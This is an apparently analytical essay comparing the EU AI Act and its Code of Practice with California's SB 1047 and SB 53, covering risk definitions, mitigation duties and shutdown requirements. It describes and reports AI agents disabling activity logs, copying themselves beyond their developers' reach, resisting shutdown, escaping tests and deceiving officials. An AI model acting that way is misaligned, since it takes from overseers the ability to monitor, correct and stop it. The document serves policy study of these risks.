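On the strictest reading, the kind of risk must be unique to the most advanced models. Almost nothing would then qualify, since older models can already help with hacking and disinformation. On a second reading, the level of risk matters, so weapons advice counts if the most advanced models make an attack significantly more likely or severe than weaker models do. On the third and broadest reading, the most advanced models only need to have the capability behind the risk, even if other models share it. Ordinary text generation would be enough, and large-scale errors and discrimination could count.

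Hacker and colleagues prefer the third reading but conclude that the second prevails. The Commission's guidelines treat high-impact capabilities as specific to the most advanced models, and recital 110 describes systemic risk as increasing with capability.

Under the second reading, a provider could argue that a risk isn't specific to advanced models if older models already create most of it. For example, a would-be poisoner might have a 1 in 10,000 chance of success without AI, a 50 in 10,000 chance with a two-year-old model, and a 52 in 10,000 chance with the newest one. The newest model makes success 52 times as likely as it would be without AI, but only 4 percent more likely than with the old model. A Californian developer couldn't use this argument to escape SB 53's weapons clause, because that law excludes only information that is public from a source other than a foundation model.

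The hospital example is also hard to fit to the definition. The newest models probably confuse units less often than older ones, so the risk per dose may fall as capability rises. But hospitals might hand over dosing only because the newest models are so good, and then the total number of errors could rise. The Act doesn't specify whether to compare the risk per dose or the total number of errors. The scenario in which banks and ministries gradually hand over decisions fits the definition more easily, because they would be unlikely to rely on a model that was often wrong.

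Tying the definition to the most advanced models also creates what Hacker and colleagues call a moving target. A model can drop out of that group when a competitor releases something stronger, even though it is as dangerous as before. The compute threshold reduces this problem because an older model stays above 10^25 FLOP until the Commission raises the figure.

### Classification and the idea of reach

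Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a model enters the regulated class if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes of models above the compute threshold. The Commission can also add a model by deciding, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, that it has "capabilities or an impact" equivalent to those of models with high-impact capabilities.

For such a decision, the EU AI Act's *Annex XIII* (2024) lists seven criteria:

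- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the training compute;
- the modalities, meaning the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences;
- the results of capability tests, including how autonomously the model works, how well it learns new tasks and which tools it can use;
- its impact on the internal market due to its reach, which the Act presumes once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access;
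- the number of registered end users.

The criteria suggest different catastrophes. Autonomy and tools matter most if the model itself might do harm, and biological sequences matter if it might help someone work with pathogens. The two criteria on users suggest harm through dependence, in which thousands of companies rely on one model and all suffer from the same fault. They are a poor guide to the risk of misuse or loss of control, because a terrorist attack may need only one user and a model could escape from a laboratory before it has any customers.

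*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, an external study published by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes a way to measure a model's reach, defined as the number of people who interact with it directly. The study considers risks such as bias, which grow with wide use even if the model is well behind the frontier. Under the proposal, providers with a few thousand users would not have to report, while models used by millions could trigger more oversight, according to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*.

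Counting direct users would miss people who depend on a model indirectly. If 300 bank employees used a model to decide on loans for two million customers, the count would be 300. There is also a legal obstacle, because a bias that appears equally in older models is hard to describe as specific to high-impact capabilities. The Commission's best argument for regulating a popular but unremarkable model would rest on the words "or an impact" in Article 51. Recital 111 supports this argument a little, since it allows thresholds to reflect how many users a model may affect. Hacker and colleagues nevertheless read the annex as dependent on the definition, which focuses on the most advanced models.

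### Whether capability alone is enough

Lawyers can also disagree about whether a very capable model automatically belongs in the systemic-risk class. Article 51 requires a model to meet "any of the following conditions", and the first is that it has high-impact capabilities. Read literally, the article does not require proof of a separate danger.

Hacker and colleagues reject the literal reading. They argue that a model counts as systemically risky only if it has high-impact capabilities and also poses a systemic risk as Article 3(65) defines it. Otherwise, they say, the Act would classify a model as systemically risky even if near-perfect safeguards against harmful behavior kept it from posing such a risk.

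Article 52 gives them some support. It lets a provider argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risks although it meets the capability condition, which would be pointless if high capability always put a model in the class. But the provider has to make the case, and the word "exceptionally" implies that few will succeed. The most natural way to reconcile the articles is to read them as putting a highly capable model in the class unless its provider can show that the risk is absent, without the Commission having to prove a risk first.

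Near-perfect guardrails are a weaker example than they seem. Providers of models in the class must reduce the risks they find, so if good safeguards removed a model from the class, its provider would no longer have a legal duty to maintain them. Users might also find a way around the safeguards. A model that had never learned any chemistry, biology or programming would be a better candidate for the exception, though it might not match the most advanced models.

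This dispute affects how much of a threat model the Act needs. On the literal reading, officials can regulate a model because it is powerful, without explaining how it could hurt anyone. If Hacker and colleagues are right, someone has to connect the model's abilities to a particular danger.

### The scenarios in recital 110

Recital 110 of the Act describes those dangers. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs in an EU law's preamble that explain the reasons for the law. In *Nilsson* (1998), the EU's Court of Justice held that a preamble has no binding force and can't justify departing from the law's provisions. But courts use recitals to interpret unclear wording, and much of the wording in Article 3(65) is unclear.

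The recital begins with broad effects, including major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, and harm to democratic processes. It introduces them with "include, but are not limited to", so the list is open. It then turns to risks that "international approaches" had identified:

- deliberate misuse, and unintended problems of control relating to alignment with human intent, which means whether a model does what people want;
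- lower barriers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- offensive cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws;
- the use of tools to control physical systems or interfere with critical infrastructure;
- models that copy themselves or train other models;
- harmful bias and discrimination;
- disinformation and harm to privacy that threaten democratic values and human rights;
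- an event that sets off a chain reaction affecting up to an entire city, field of activity or community.

The first two groups of scenarios in Europe and America overlap heavily, but the AI Act's recital also includes accidents, which SB 53's definition appears to leave out. The recital lists self-replication without requiring that it could lead to mass injury. It also lists models that train other models, which SB 53's pathways do not include, although a model could pass a dangerous tendency to its successors without escaping.

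The chain reaction scenario is the closest thing to a threshold for the size of a catastrophe. It suggests harm on the scale of a city, but the words "up to" make this an upper example rather than a minimum, and a city may have twenty thousand inhabitants or ten million. The recital also lists discrimination alongside nuclear weapons. Discrimination could harm millions of people through small wrongs without a single disaster, and a definition based on how widely harm spreads can cover that.

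### The Code's list of risks

The Code of Practice turns this broad description into something a company can assess. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI have signed it, Elon Musk's company has signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta has refused to sign (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Meta must still comply with the Act, but can do so in another way.

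Appendix 1 of the safety chapter starts with the five types of risk in Article 3(65): risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. A signatory must look for risks of these types that its model could create and decide which are systemic. A systemic risk must have the features in the Act's definition. The appendix adds features that strengthen the case, such as harm that develops quickly, cascades or is hard to reverse, and "asymmetric" impact, in which a few people or events can cause very large harm. This last feature fits the cult member's attack much better than the Act's language about the value chain.

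Signatories have no such choice about four specified risks, which they must always assess.

| Risk | The Code's definition, in short | Closest pathway in SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) | Enabling attacks or accidents, including by significantly lowering barriers for attackers or increasing the possible impact | Expert-level help in creating or releasing a weapon |
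| Loss of control | People losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | A model evading the control of its developer or user |
| Cyber offence | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including by significantly lowering barriers for attackers or increasing the possible impact | A cyberattack without meaningful human oversight |
| Harmful manipulation | Enabling the strategic distortion of beliefs or behavior by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers | None |

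The CBRN definition covers the acquisition of weapons and materials, so it would include a model that planned the theft of a finished nerve agent shell. It also covers accidents, such as a graduate student following a model's advice in a legitimate experiment and releasing a pathogen by mistake.

Deciding whether a model is "significantly lowering the barriers" requires a comparison with what attackers could do without it, much like the test that California's legislators dropped from SB 1047. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, novices with AI models did no better at completing the core laboratory tasks than novices without them. The trial is therefore direct evidence on this part of the definition, but it doesn't settle whether models make skilled attackers more dangerous, which the definition also covers.

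The Code covers cyberattacks by people who use a model as a tool, such as the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025. The hackers approved the important steps in that campaign, which probably puts it outside SB 53's clause but makes no difference under the Code.

The Code defines loss of control by what people can no longer do, while SB 53's evasion clause covers the model's own behavior. A model that copies itself to a server its developer can't reach falls under both. It is less clear whether the Code's definition covers the case of the chemical plant engineer who approved 300 changes without understanding them. She could have switched the agent off at any moment, but she probably could not reliably direct it.

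Harmful manipulation has no equivalent in the American definitions. The target may be an electorate or a single official, so the definition could cover a model that spent weeks deceiving a defense minister about an enemy's plans. The Code emphasizes long exchanges and influence that people can't reasonably detect, and it sets no minimum number of people who must be persuaded.

### Capabilities and propensities

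The appendix also lists possible sources of risk, and separates a model's capabilities from its propensities, meaning what it tends to do. The capabilities include weapons knowledge, offensive hacking, persuasion, long-term planning, evading human oversight, self-replication and automating AI research. They also include reasoning about itself, such as recognizing when somebody is testing it. The propensities include misalignment with human intent, deception, resistance to changes in its goals, seeking power and colluding with other models.

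The distinction between capability and propensity affects how a developer tests for danger. A capability test would show whether an agent can switch off the log of its actions. To test its propensity, the developer would have to give the agent a task that the log obstructs and see whether it disables the log without permission. An agent that is able to disable the log but has no tendency to do so might be safe in ordinary use but dangerous if a criminal ordered it to.

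One propensity on the Code's list is "lawlessness", meaning that a model acts without reasonable regard for the legal duties of a person in a similar position. SB 1047 also compared models with people, but it relied on criminal offenses, which raised the difficult question of what a model intended. The Code's definition lets a tester compare a model's behavior with a legal duty without judging its intent.

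Discriminatory bias and hallucination, the tendency to make things up, also appear among the propensities. Neither is one of the four specified risks, and Hacker and colleagues see this as part of a gap in the Code's protection of fundamental rights. A signatory can still identify such a risk through its wider search, but they doubt that companies will give it as much attention as the specified risks. Their concern seems justified, because a company that overlooks loss of control has plainly failed to follow the Code, but it can cite the restrictive definition of systemic risk to defend a decision that its model's bias isn't systemic.

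### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The European Commission's press release announcing the change, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, lists the Code's four risks and adds threats to fundamental rights. This suggests that the Commission doesn't regard the four as a complete list, although a press release can't amend the Code.

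The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said that about ten companies received the questions on safety, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. She considers today's risks mainly a matter of cybersecurity, and sees biological weapons and terrorists' access to advanced models as possible future problems.

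The summer's incidents shifted the Commission's attention to loss of control. On 11 September, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that providers should get their models under control and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel on 9 October to discuss loss-of-control incidents.

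On 6 November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped from tests and entered other companies' systems. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. The question about Europe makes sense under a definition of systemic risk that requires an impact on the Union market. Virkkunen told reporters that the companies had filed reports but the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She also said the companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026).

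Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Difficulty in monitoring models is a possible cause of future loss of control, whether or not an incident has occurred. Uuk also describes an open letter urging the EU to move from requests for information to evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. The public record so far shows how seriously the Commission takes escaping agents but offers no comparable guidance on harmful manipulation.

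Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that some lawyers doubt the Act covers the incidents at all, because they think its research exemption covers testing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model does exclude models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". On this view, the rules would not cover an agent that escaped from a test of an unreleased model, even if it attacked a European hospital.

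The Commission has some good replies. The exemption wouldn't naturally cover tests of a model already on sale. Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the capability condition, which can happen before release, and recital 110 describes systemic risk as arising throughout a model's lifecycle. But a recital can't override an exemption in the articles, and a duty to notify doesn't prove that every other duty applies during testing. SB 53 avoids this problem by including "development" in its definition of catastrophic risk.

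## What developers must do about misuse and about loss of control

SB 53 lists evading control among its routes to catastrophe, but it does not forbid companies from releasing a model that is likely to evade control. SB 1047 did not list evasion separately, but it would have banned releasing such a model if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable. The threats covered by a law's duties can therefore differ from those in its definitions, and only the duties require companies to change what they do.

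### What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047's central standard, borrowed from negligence law, required developers to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In AGORA's copy of the bill, a court judging that care could consider the quality of the developer's safety protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with those of similar companies, and how rigorously the developer investigated risks. None of these factors was conclusive, so a developer couldn't prove reasonable care just by showing that its practices matched those of its rivals.

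Before training a model, the developer had to protect it against sophisticated thieves, be able to shut it down, and adopt a written safety protocol precise enough for an outsider to check. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for critical harm, including harm from later modifications, and how the tests would account for the possibility that the model could help create another dangerous model.

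This timing is better suited to preventing theft and loss of control than ordinary misuse. A terrorist can't get a model's help until he has access to it, but a thief can copy the weights months before release, and a model in training may already be able to act on the developer's computers. An early plan also helps prevent misuse, because the company can't design its tests around results it has already seen.

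Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or enable critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. It also had to take reasonable care to make the model's actions, and any resulting critical harm, traceable to the model. Tracing matters most for agents, which might move money or enter a network with someone else's password.

Under SB 1047, a developer could not have released a model that still posed an unreasonable risk. It also could not have used the model itself, except to train or reasonably evaluate it, so it could not have let the model write the software for its successor. The exception for evaluation now looks risky. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute recorded nineteen unsanctioned actions by agents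 across ten evaluation runs. SB 1047's ban would not have applied to reasonable tests of this kind, although the protocol and the general duty of care would have.

From 2026, SB 1047 would have required an independent auditor to check each developer's compliance every year. A senior officer would also have had to sign a yearly statement to the attorney general that assessed, among other things, the risk that following the safety protocol would not be enough to prevent critical harms.

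Companies that rent out large computing clusters also had duties. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the company had to establish who the customer was, how they were paying and whether they intended to train one. This rule addresses misuse, since an unknown customer might be a dangerous developer. It would do nothing about a well-known laboratory that loses control of a model on its own machines.

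### What SB 53 requires instead

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must publish a framework that describes how it "approaches" ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, mitigations, outside assessors and the security of unreleased model weights. The law sets no minimum standard for any of them, but the developer must follow its own framework. For example, a company doesn't have to promise to test every model for advice on pathogens, but if it makes that promise and then skips a test, the attorney general can seek a penalty.

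None of the ten subjects that an SB 53 framework must cover mentions weapons or cyberattacks by name. One covers the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model will circumvent oversight. The framework must also explain how the company reviews its risk assessments and mitigations when it decides either to release a model or to "use it extensively internally".

Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months, though a company can specify another reasonable schedule. Under a literal reading, a company that made no assessment in a quarter would have nothing to summarize. But its framework must describe how it assesses this risk, so it could skip an assessment only if the framework allowed that.

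The public learns much less about internal use. A company must publish a transparency report when it makes a new model available to third parties, and a large developer's report must summarize its risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. If a company uses a model only internally for a year, for example to write code, it does not have to publish a report on that model during the year, and the summaries sent to the state are exempt from California's public records law. This secrecy has some justification, because a detailed account of how a model got around its monitors could help someone defeat the same monitors elsewhere.

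SB 53's penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. A smaller developer that released a frontier model without any report would break the law but not face the civil penalty.

New York's final text follows the same approach. Illinois adds yearly audits from 2028. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reports that OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill as one of the country's strongest frontier safety laws. Tam, in *United States*, describes the Illinois audits as compliance audits, which suggests an important difference from SB 1047. An auditor under SB 1047 would have had to consider whether a developer had taken reasonable care. An auditor who only checks whether a company followed its own framework cannot find that the framework required too little.

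### The duty to mitigate in Europe

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Providers must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The duty to mitigate covers risks from development as well as from sale and use, although the Act's research exemption may limit this duty before release. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

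Under the Code of Practice, signatories carry out this duty in a repeated cycle. A signatory identifies the risks from a model, analyzes each one and compares the results with criteria it has set in advance. If it finds the risks acceptable, it can go ahead. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict the model or hold it back, and then assess the risks again. The criteria must include tiers based at least partly on what the model can do. For loss of control, a company might define one tier as a model's ability to hide a copy of itself on a company network for a week.

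Signatories write these criteria themselves, so the Code is closer to SB 53 than the wording of Article 55 suggests. But signatories have agreed to stop when a risk is unacceptable by their own standard, while SB 53 lets a developer publish a framework in which crossing a threshold leads only to another review.

The Code also has limited legal force. Schwab and colleagues note that providers can rely on it to demonstrate compliance, but only harmonized standards, which don't yet exist for these models, create a legal presumption of compliance. A company that hasn't signed the Code must still mitigate systemic risks, but it doesn't have to follow the Code's cycle.

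The table marks the scenario that each duty mainly serves.

| Duty | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code | Mainly serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Written before training | Published framework | Framework under the Code | Both |
| Risk assessment before release | Required, with repeatable tests | As the framework provides; summary published | Required, with adversarial testing | Both |
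| Mitigation | Reasonable care | As the framework provides | Required | Both |
| No release at too high a risk | Yes, if the risk is unreasonable | No | Under the Code, if the risk is unacceptable by the signatory's criteria | Both |
| Control of internal use | Ban at unreasonable risk, except for training and evaluation | Covered in the framework; regular summaries to the state | Under the Code, part of the decision on acceptable risk | Loss of control |
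| Security of model weights | Required before training | Described in the framework | Required | Both |
| Independent audit | Yearly from 2026 | No (Illinois: yearly from 2028) | No yearly audit | Both |
| Checks on cloud customers | Yes | No | No | Misuse |

Most of these duties apply to both misuse and loss of control because they refer to catastrophic risk or critical harm in general. Even security against theft can help with both, since a barrier that stops a thief from copying a model's weights may also stop the model from sending them out.

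### Did the duties weaken as the text became clearer?

SB 53 is, for the most part, more explicit than SB 1047 about loss of control but imposes weaker duties. It uses the phrase "loss of control", lists evasion of control as a pathway to catastrophe and mentions the circumvention of oversight, none of which appears in SB 1047. It lacks SB 1047's ban on release, standard of reasonable care and audits.

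Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* also finds duties missing from SB 53. It scores the law against ten principles and rates it "vague" on safety, partly because the law can't stop a release. It adds that SB 1047 would have scored higher on several principles. The finding about missing duties is sound, but the scores are a poor guide to catastrophic risk because SB 53 also loses points for not addressing intellectual property in training data.

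Suppose a company wants to use a new agent to maintain the company's servers, and the agent switches off its activity log in 3 of 200 tests. Under SB 1047, the company would have had to decide whether this showed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. If it did, the company could not have put the agent to work, and the attorney general could have asked a court to enforce the ban. Under SB 53, the company can put the agent to work if its framework allows that, and it would include any assessment of the risk in its next summary to the state.

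The claim is less convincing in other respects. SB 1047 already counted the "escape" of model weights and a model acting without a user's request as safety incidents, so some of SB 53's additions were only new terms. Not every duty became weaker, either. SB 53 normally requires a report devoted to internal use four times a year, while SB 1047 required no regular report of this kind.

SB 53 also changed when the state can seek a penalty. SB 1047 would have allowed a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of a model's training compute for a first violation, or $10 million for a model that cost $100 million to train, but only if the violation caused harm or created an imminent threat to public safety. Otherwise, the attorney general would mainly have sought a court order. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, which is only 0.2 percent of revenue for a company that earns $500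 million, but the state can seek them for a broken promise that hurt nobody.

SB 53 is also weaker than SB 1047 on misuse. If the company's tests had shown that the model could teach someone to grow a pathogen, SB 1047 could have blocked the release, while SB 53 would have left the decision to the company's framework. The weakening may even be greater for misuse than for loss of control, because SB 53 dropped the checks on cloud customers and added no misuse provision comparable to the internal-use reports.

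### Duties in twenty other jurisdictions

Schwab and colleagues studied what governments require when the leading developers are based elsewhere. Their working paper covers twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, the United Kingdom, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya. None was home to a company that had trained a model above SB 53's compute threshold. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched for laws, official guidance, strategies and bills. They coded each relevant provision under risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions or incident reporting, and asked outside experts to check the results. If a complete search found no provision, they recorded that as well.

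The researchers normally included a document only if it defined general-purpose AI or addressed a risk specific to it. They treated loss of control and "CBRN uplift", meaning significant help with CBRN weapons, as "brightlines", so they also included documents that covered only AI in general if they had a provision on either risk. They argue that these risks come with advanced general capabilities and not with narrow systems. That is debatable for biology, since a specialized model trained on genetic sequences might also help somebody design a pathogen.

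The search found 101 documents with 382 relevant provisions, only 22 percent of which were in binding law. Of the provisions on risk assessment, 11 covered loss of control, 11 covered CBRN uplift and 21 covered fundamental rights. Five of the loss-of-control provisions applied before a model's release, and all five were European. South Korea's law places binding duties on developers but doesn't name any catastrophic risk.

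The paper's abstract states that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers, but its detailed findings list Article 30 of Korea's Framework Act as imposing one. Such duties are rare either way. Of 136 provisions on evaluation, only six were in binding law, and 90 allowed or required self-assessment.

The types of test also differed. Human uplift testing, a test for misuse, measures how much a model adds to what a person could already do. It appeared twice, in the EU's Code and in a British document on evaluation methods. Controllability testing, which checks whether people can stop or override a system, appeared four times, three of them in one framework from New South Wales. That framework is mandatory for the Australian state's own agencies and covers whether a system resists being shut down, deceives people or tries to preserve itself. It therefore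 requires agencies that use AI to consider loss of control, but places no such duty on the developer that trained the model.

Of the 127 prohibitions, 90 concerned a use of AI, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. Only one addressed CBRN weapons, and none took effect at a set capability threshold. Ordinary criminal law in these places usually forbids helping to make a nerve agent, with or without AI, but the study left out general laws like these, along with defense and national security rules.

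The study has other limits. The researchers chose the jurisdictions deliberately, so the percentages don't describe the world as a whole. They coded what documents require but didn't observe whether anyone complies. They also concede that they built their categories partly from the EU AI Act, which helps explain why the EU covers them most completely. Counting provisions shows how much a government has written on a subject but doesn't measure how strong its rules are.

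### Disclosure or mitigation

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, calls SB 53 a good first step but a poor model for federal law. ARI mainly objects that the law does not require a company to reduce a serious catastrophic risk it discovers in a model already on sale. ARI adds that a company could announce that it does almost nothing about these risks, or drop a commitment by publishing a new policy.

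The objection is slightly overstated. SB 53 defines a framework as protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate" catastrophic risks, so the attorney general could argue that a document promising nothing isn't a framework. A framework that promises little would probably qualify, though. ARI is right that companies can easily abandon commitments. They have 30 days to publish a material change and their reasons for it, so a company could weaken a safeguard, release a model the next day and explain the change a few weeks later.

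Defenders of SB 53 reply that governments don't yet know enough to write good technical rules. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and their colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment and elsewhere describe an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may lock in ineffective policies, but if they act late they may leave society unprotected. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by letting companies design their own risk management but requiring them to disclose the evidence behind it. AEI considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

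Detailed rules can become outdated. If a law in 2023 had required every model to pass a fixed set of questions about dangerous chemistry, an agent in 2026 could pass the test and still break into a company's network. Legislators could have required mitigation without this problem by using a standard like SB 1047's reasonable care, which didn't prescribe particular tests, and what counts as reasonable can change with the technology. Such a standard gives companies less certainty, because a developer might learn only in court which risks were unreasonable.

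Disclosure also produces good evidence only if somebody can check it. Singer, Ziosi and their colleagues say SB 53's approach lets government bodies verify what companies claim, but the statute gives officials no general power to inspect a laboratory or test its models. ARI expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It quotes *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which warns that "transparency alone is insufficient" and points to tobacco companies, which distorted public understanding despite the available evidence. That report first outlined the "trust but verify" approach that SB 53 follows. Singer, Ziosi and their colleagues also write that California needs a stronger system of evaluation.

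The case for disclosure first is strongest when small failures come before large ones. If a company reports that an agent disabled its log, officials and other laboratories have time to respond. The agents that broke out of tests in 2026 provided warnings of this kind. The case is weaker for pathogens, because the first successful attack could kill millions of people. After such an attack, a published risk assessment would mainly help investigators establish what the company knew.

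## Shutdown requirements

SB 1047 would have required every developer of a covered model to put in place, before training began, a way to switch the model off. In AGORA's copy of the final text, a "full shutdown" means stopping the training of a covered model, along with every covered model and derivative the developer controls. Derivatives include unmodified copies and copies combined with other software, so a company that sold one model under three product names would have had to be able to stop all three.

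The bill required developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown but mostly let them decide when to do so. A developer's safety protocol had to describe in detail the conditions for a full shutdown, but the bill listed none itself. If a developer had promised in its protocol to shut down a model that copied itself out of the company's network, for example, it would have had to keep that promise, because the bill required developers to implement their protocols as written. A developer that chose conditions that could never be met would have satisfied the requirement to describe them, but it might still have failed its general duty to take reasonable care.

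SB 1047 would not have let any official shut down a model directly, although the attorney general could have asked a court to enforce the bill. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, the bill didn't prescribe a shutdown method, so a developer could have used a software command or cut the power to its servers.

In early versions of the bill, a developer needed a shutdown capability only until it could make a "positive safety determination", so a developer that could make one before training never needed the capability. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* explains that this determination required good grounds to rule out any hazardous capability, with some margin for safety. The bill later replaced the determination with an exemption based on reasonable assurance of safety, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* then proposed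 removing.

The final text required a shutdown capability for every covered model, whatever its test results. The early draft treated this capability as a precaution until it was known what a model could do. The final text makes more sense if a model may pass its tests and turn out to be dangerous later, because somebody gives it new tools or the tests missed something.

### What has to go right

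Switching a model off prevents a catastrophe only if the dangerous copies run on machines the developer controls, somebody notices the danger in time, and the model doesn't prevent the shutdown. Stopping the model also has to do less harm than letting it run.

A loss of control best meets these conditions when the company catches it early, on its own machines. Suppose an agent that maintains a company's servers starts opening accounts with outside cloud providers one night. An alarm alerts an engineer, she stops every copy, and the company loses a night's work. If the model is still in training, the company loses only time and money by stopping it, because no customer depends on it yet.

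Shutdown requirements are less suited to misuse. If a hacker needs the model at every step, the developer can close his account without shutting the model down for everyone else. If a cult member has already saved instructions for growing a pathogen, a shutdown won't stop him from using them. When harm builds slowly, there is no obvious moment to shut the model down.

SB 1047 didn't expressly require developers to test the shutdown switch on a model that resisted it. The word "capability" implies that the switch must work, but a company could have tested it only on models that didn't resist and claimed to comply. This gap looks more serious now than in 2024 because AI agents have not always stopped when people told them to, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*.

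### Copies outside the developer's control

Supporters of open-weight models objected that a developer can't stop copies of its model on other people's computers. A duty to stop every copy would therefore have amounted to a ban on publishing weights. Senator Wiener responded by amending the bill to limit the duty to copies under the developer's control. The final definition applies the phrase "controlled by a developer" to both models and derivatives, and the section-by-section summary confirms that the requirement doesn't cover open-weight copies that other people use.

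The objection was sound, because no company could have complied with such a duty after publishing its weights. But under the amendment, a shutdown would do least about models with published weights, which are the hardest to withdraw. If testers found after publication that a model could plan an attack on a water company, the laboratory could switch off its own servers, but thousands of downloaded copies would keep running. SB 1047's main protection against this was its ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, which could help only if the developer recognized the danger before publication.

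A thief's copy is also outside the developer's control. After a theft, the developer might even want to keep its own copy running to find out what the thief could do with the stolen one. The version of SB 1047 before the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection would also have required companies that operated computing clusters to be able to shut down any resources a customer was using to train an advanced model. This could have stopped a thief who rented a large cluster to train the stolen model further. But running a finished model takes far less computing power, and a thief with enough hardware could do it at home.

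The definition of "full shutdown" doesn't cover a copy that escapes by itself. If a model copies itself to a rented server that the developer can't reach, the developer can complete a full shutdown while that copy keeps running.

A court would probably read "controlled" as referring to control of the computers, so the duty would still cover a model that resists shutdown on the developer's own machines. A lawyer might argue that the developer no longer controls such a model, but then the duty would lapse just when the developer needed to shut the model down.

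### Models that people depend on

A developer carrying out a full shutdown had to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. The bill didn't specify how to weigh that risk against the danger of leaving the model on.

Suppose 200 hospitals use a model to set drug doses, and a fault in it kills about one patient a day. If the developer stops the model without warning, 20 patients die before the staff can go back to setting doses by hand. Stopping it saves lives only if repairing the fault while the model keeps running would take more than 20 days. The developer might have to decide within hours, with poor estimates of the death toll and the repair time.

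A model that balances a power grid presents a similar problem, since stopping it abruptly could cause a blackout. The case for leaving a model on gets stronger as more people depend on it, and a developer that earned its revenue from those people would also have a financial reason to keep it running. Backup systems would make stopping safer, but SB 1047 didn't require hospitals or grid operators to have them.

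### SB 53 drops the requirement

In July 2025, Wiener agreed to amend his new bill, SB 53, to require large developers to disclose whether they could fully shut down a model in a critical incident. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) emphasizes that the amendment would not have required developers to have this capability, and that the disclosure applied only to developers that kept control of their models. Few companies would have wanted to publish that they could not shut down a model, so the disclosure might still have encouraged them to build the capability.

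SB 53, the enacted law, requires neither the shutdown capability nor the disclosure. A large developer must describe how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, but it can choose whether to include a shutdown in its plans. In July 2026, Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, said that no law guaranteed that companies could shut down a system that escaped human control, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). He was supporting a federal bill, but his description fits SB 53.

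### Who may order a stop

The EU's AI Act lets a public authority order a stop. The main federal proposals of 2026 would do the same, but none has become law.

| Text | Who decides | Grounds | What can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Necessary and appropriate to enforce the rules | Availability on the EU market |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of homeland security | A listed incident has occurred | Use of the model, or some users' access |
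| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | Development, deployment or internal use |
| Anthropic's draft | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Foreseeable and imminent risk above California's harm threshold | Release or use |

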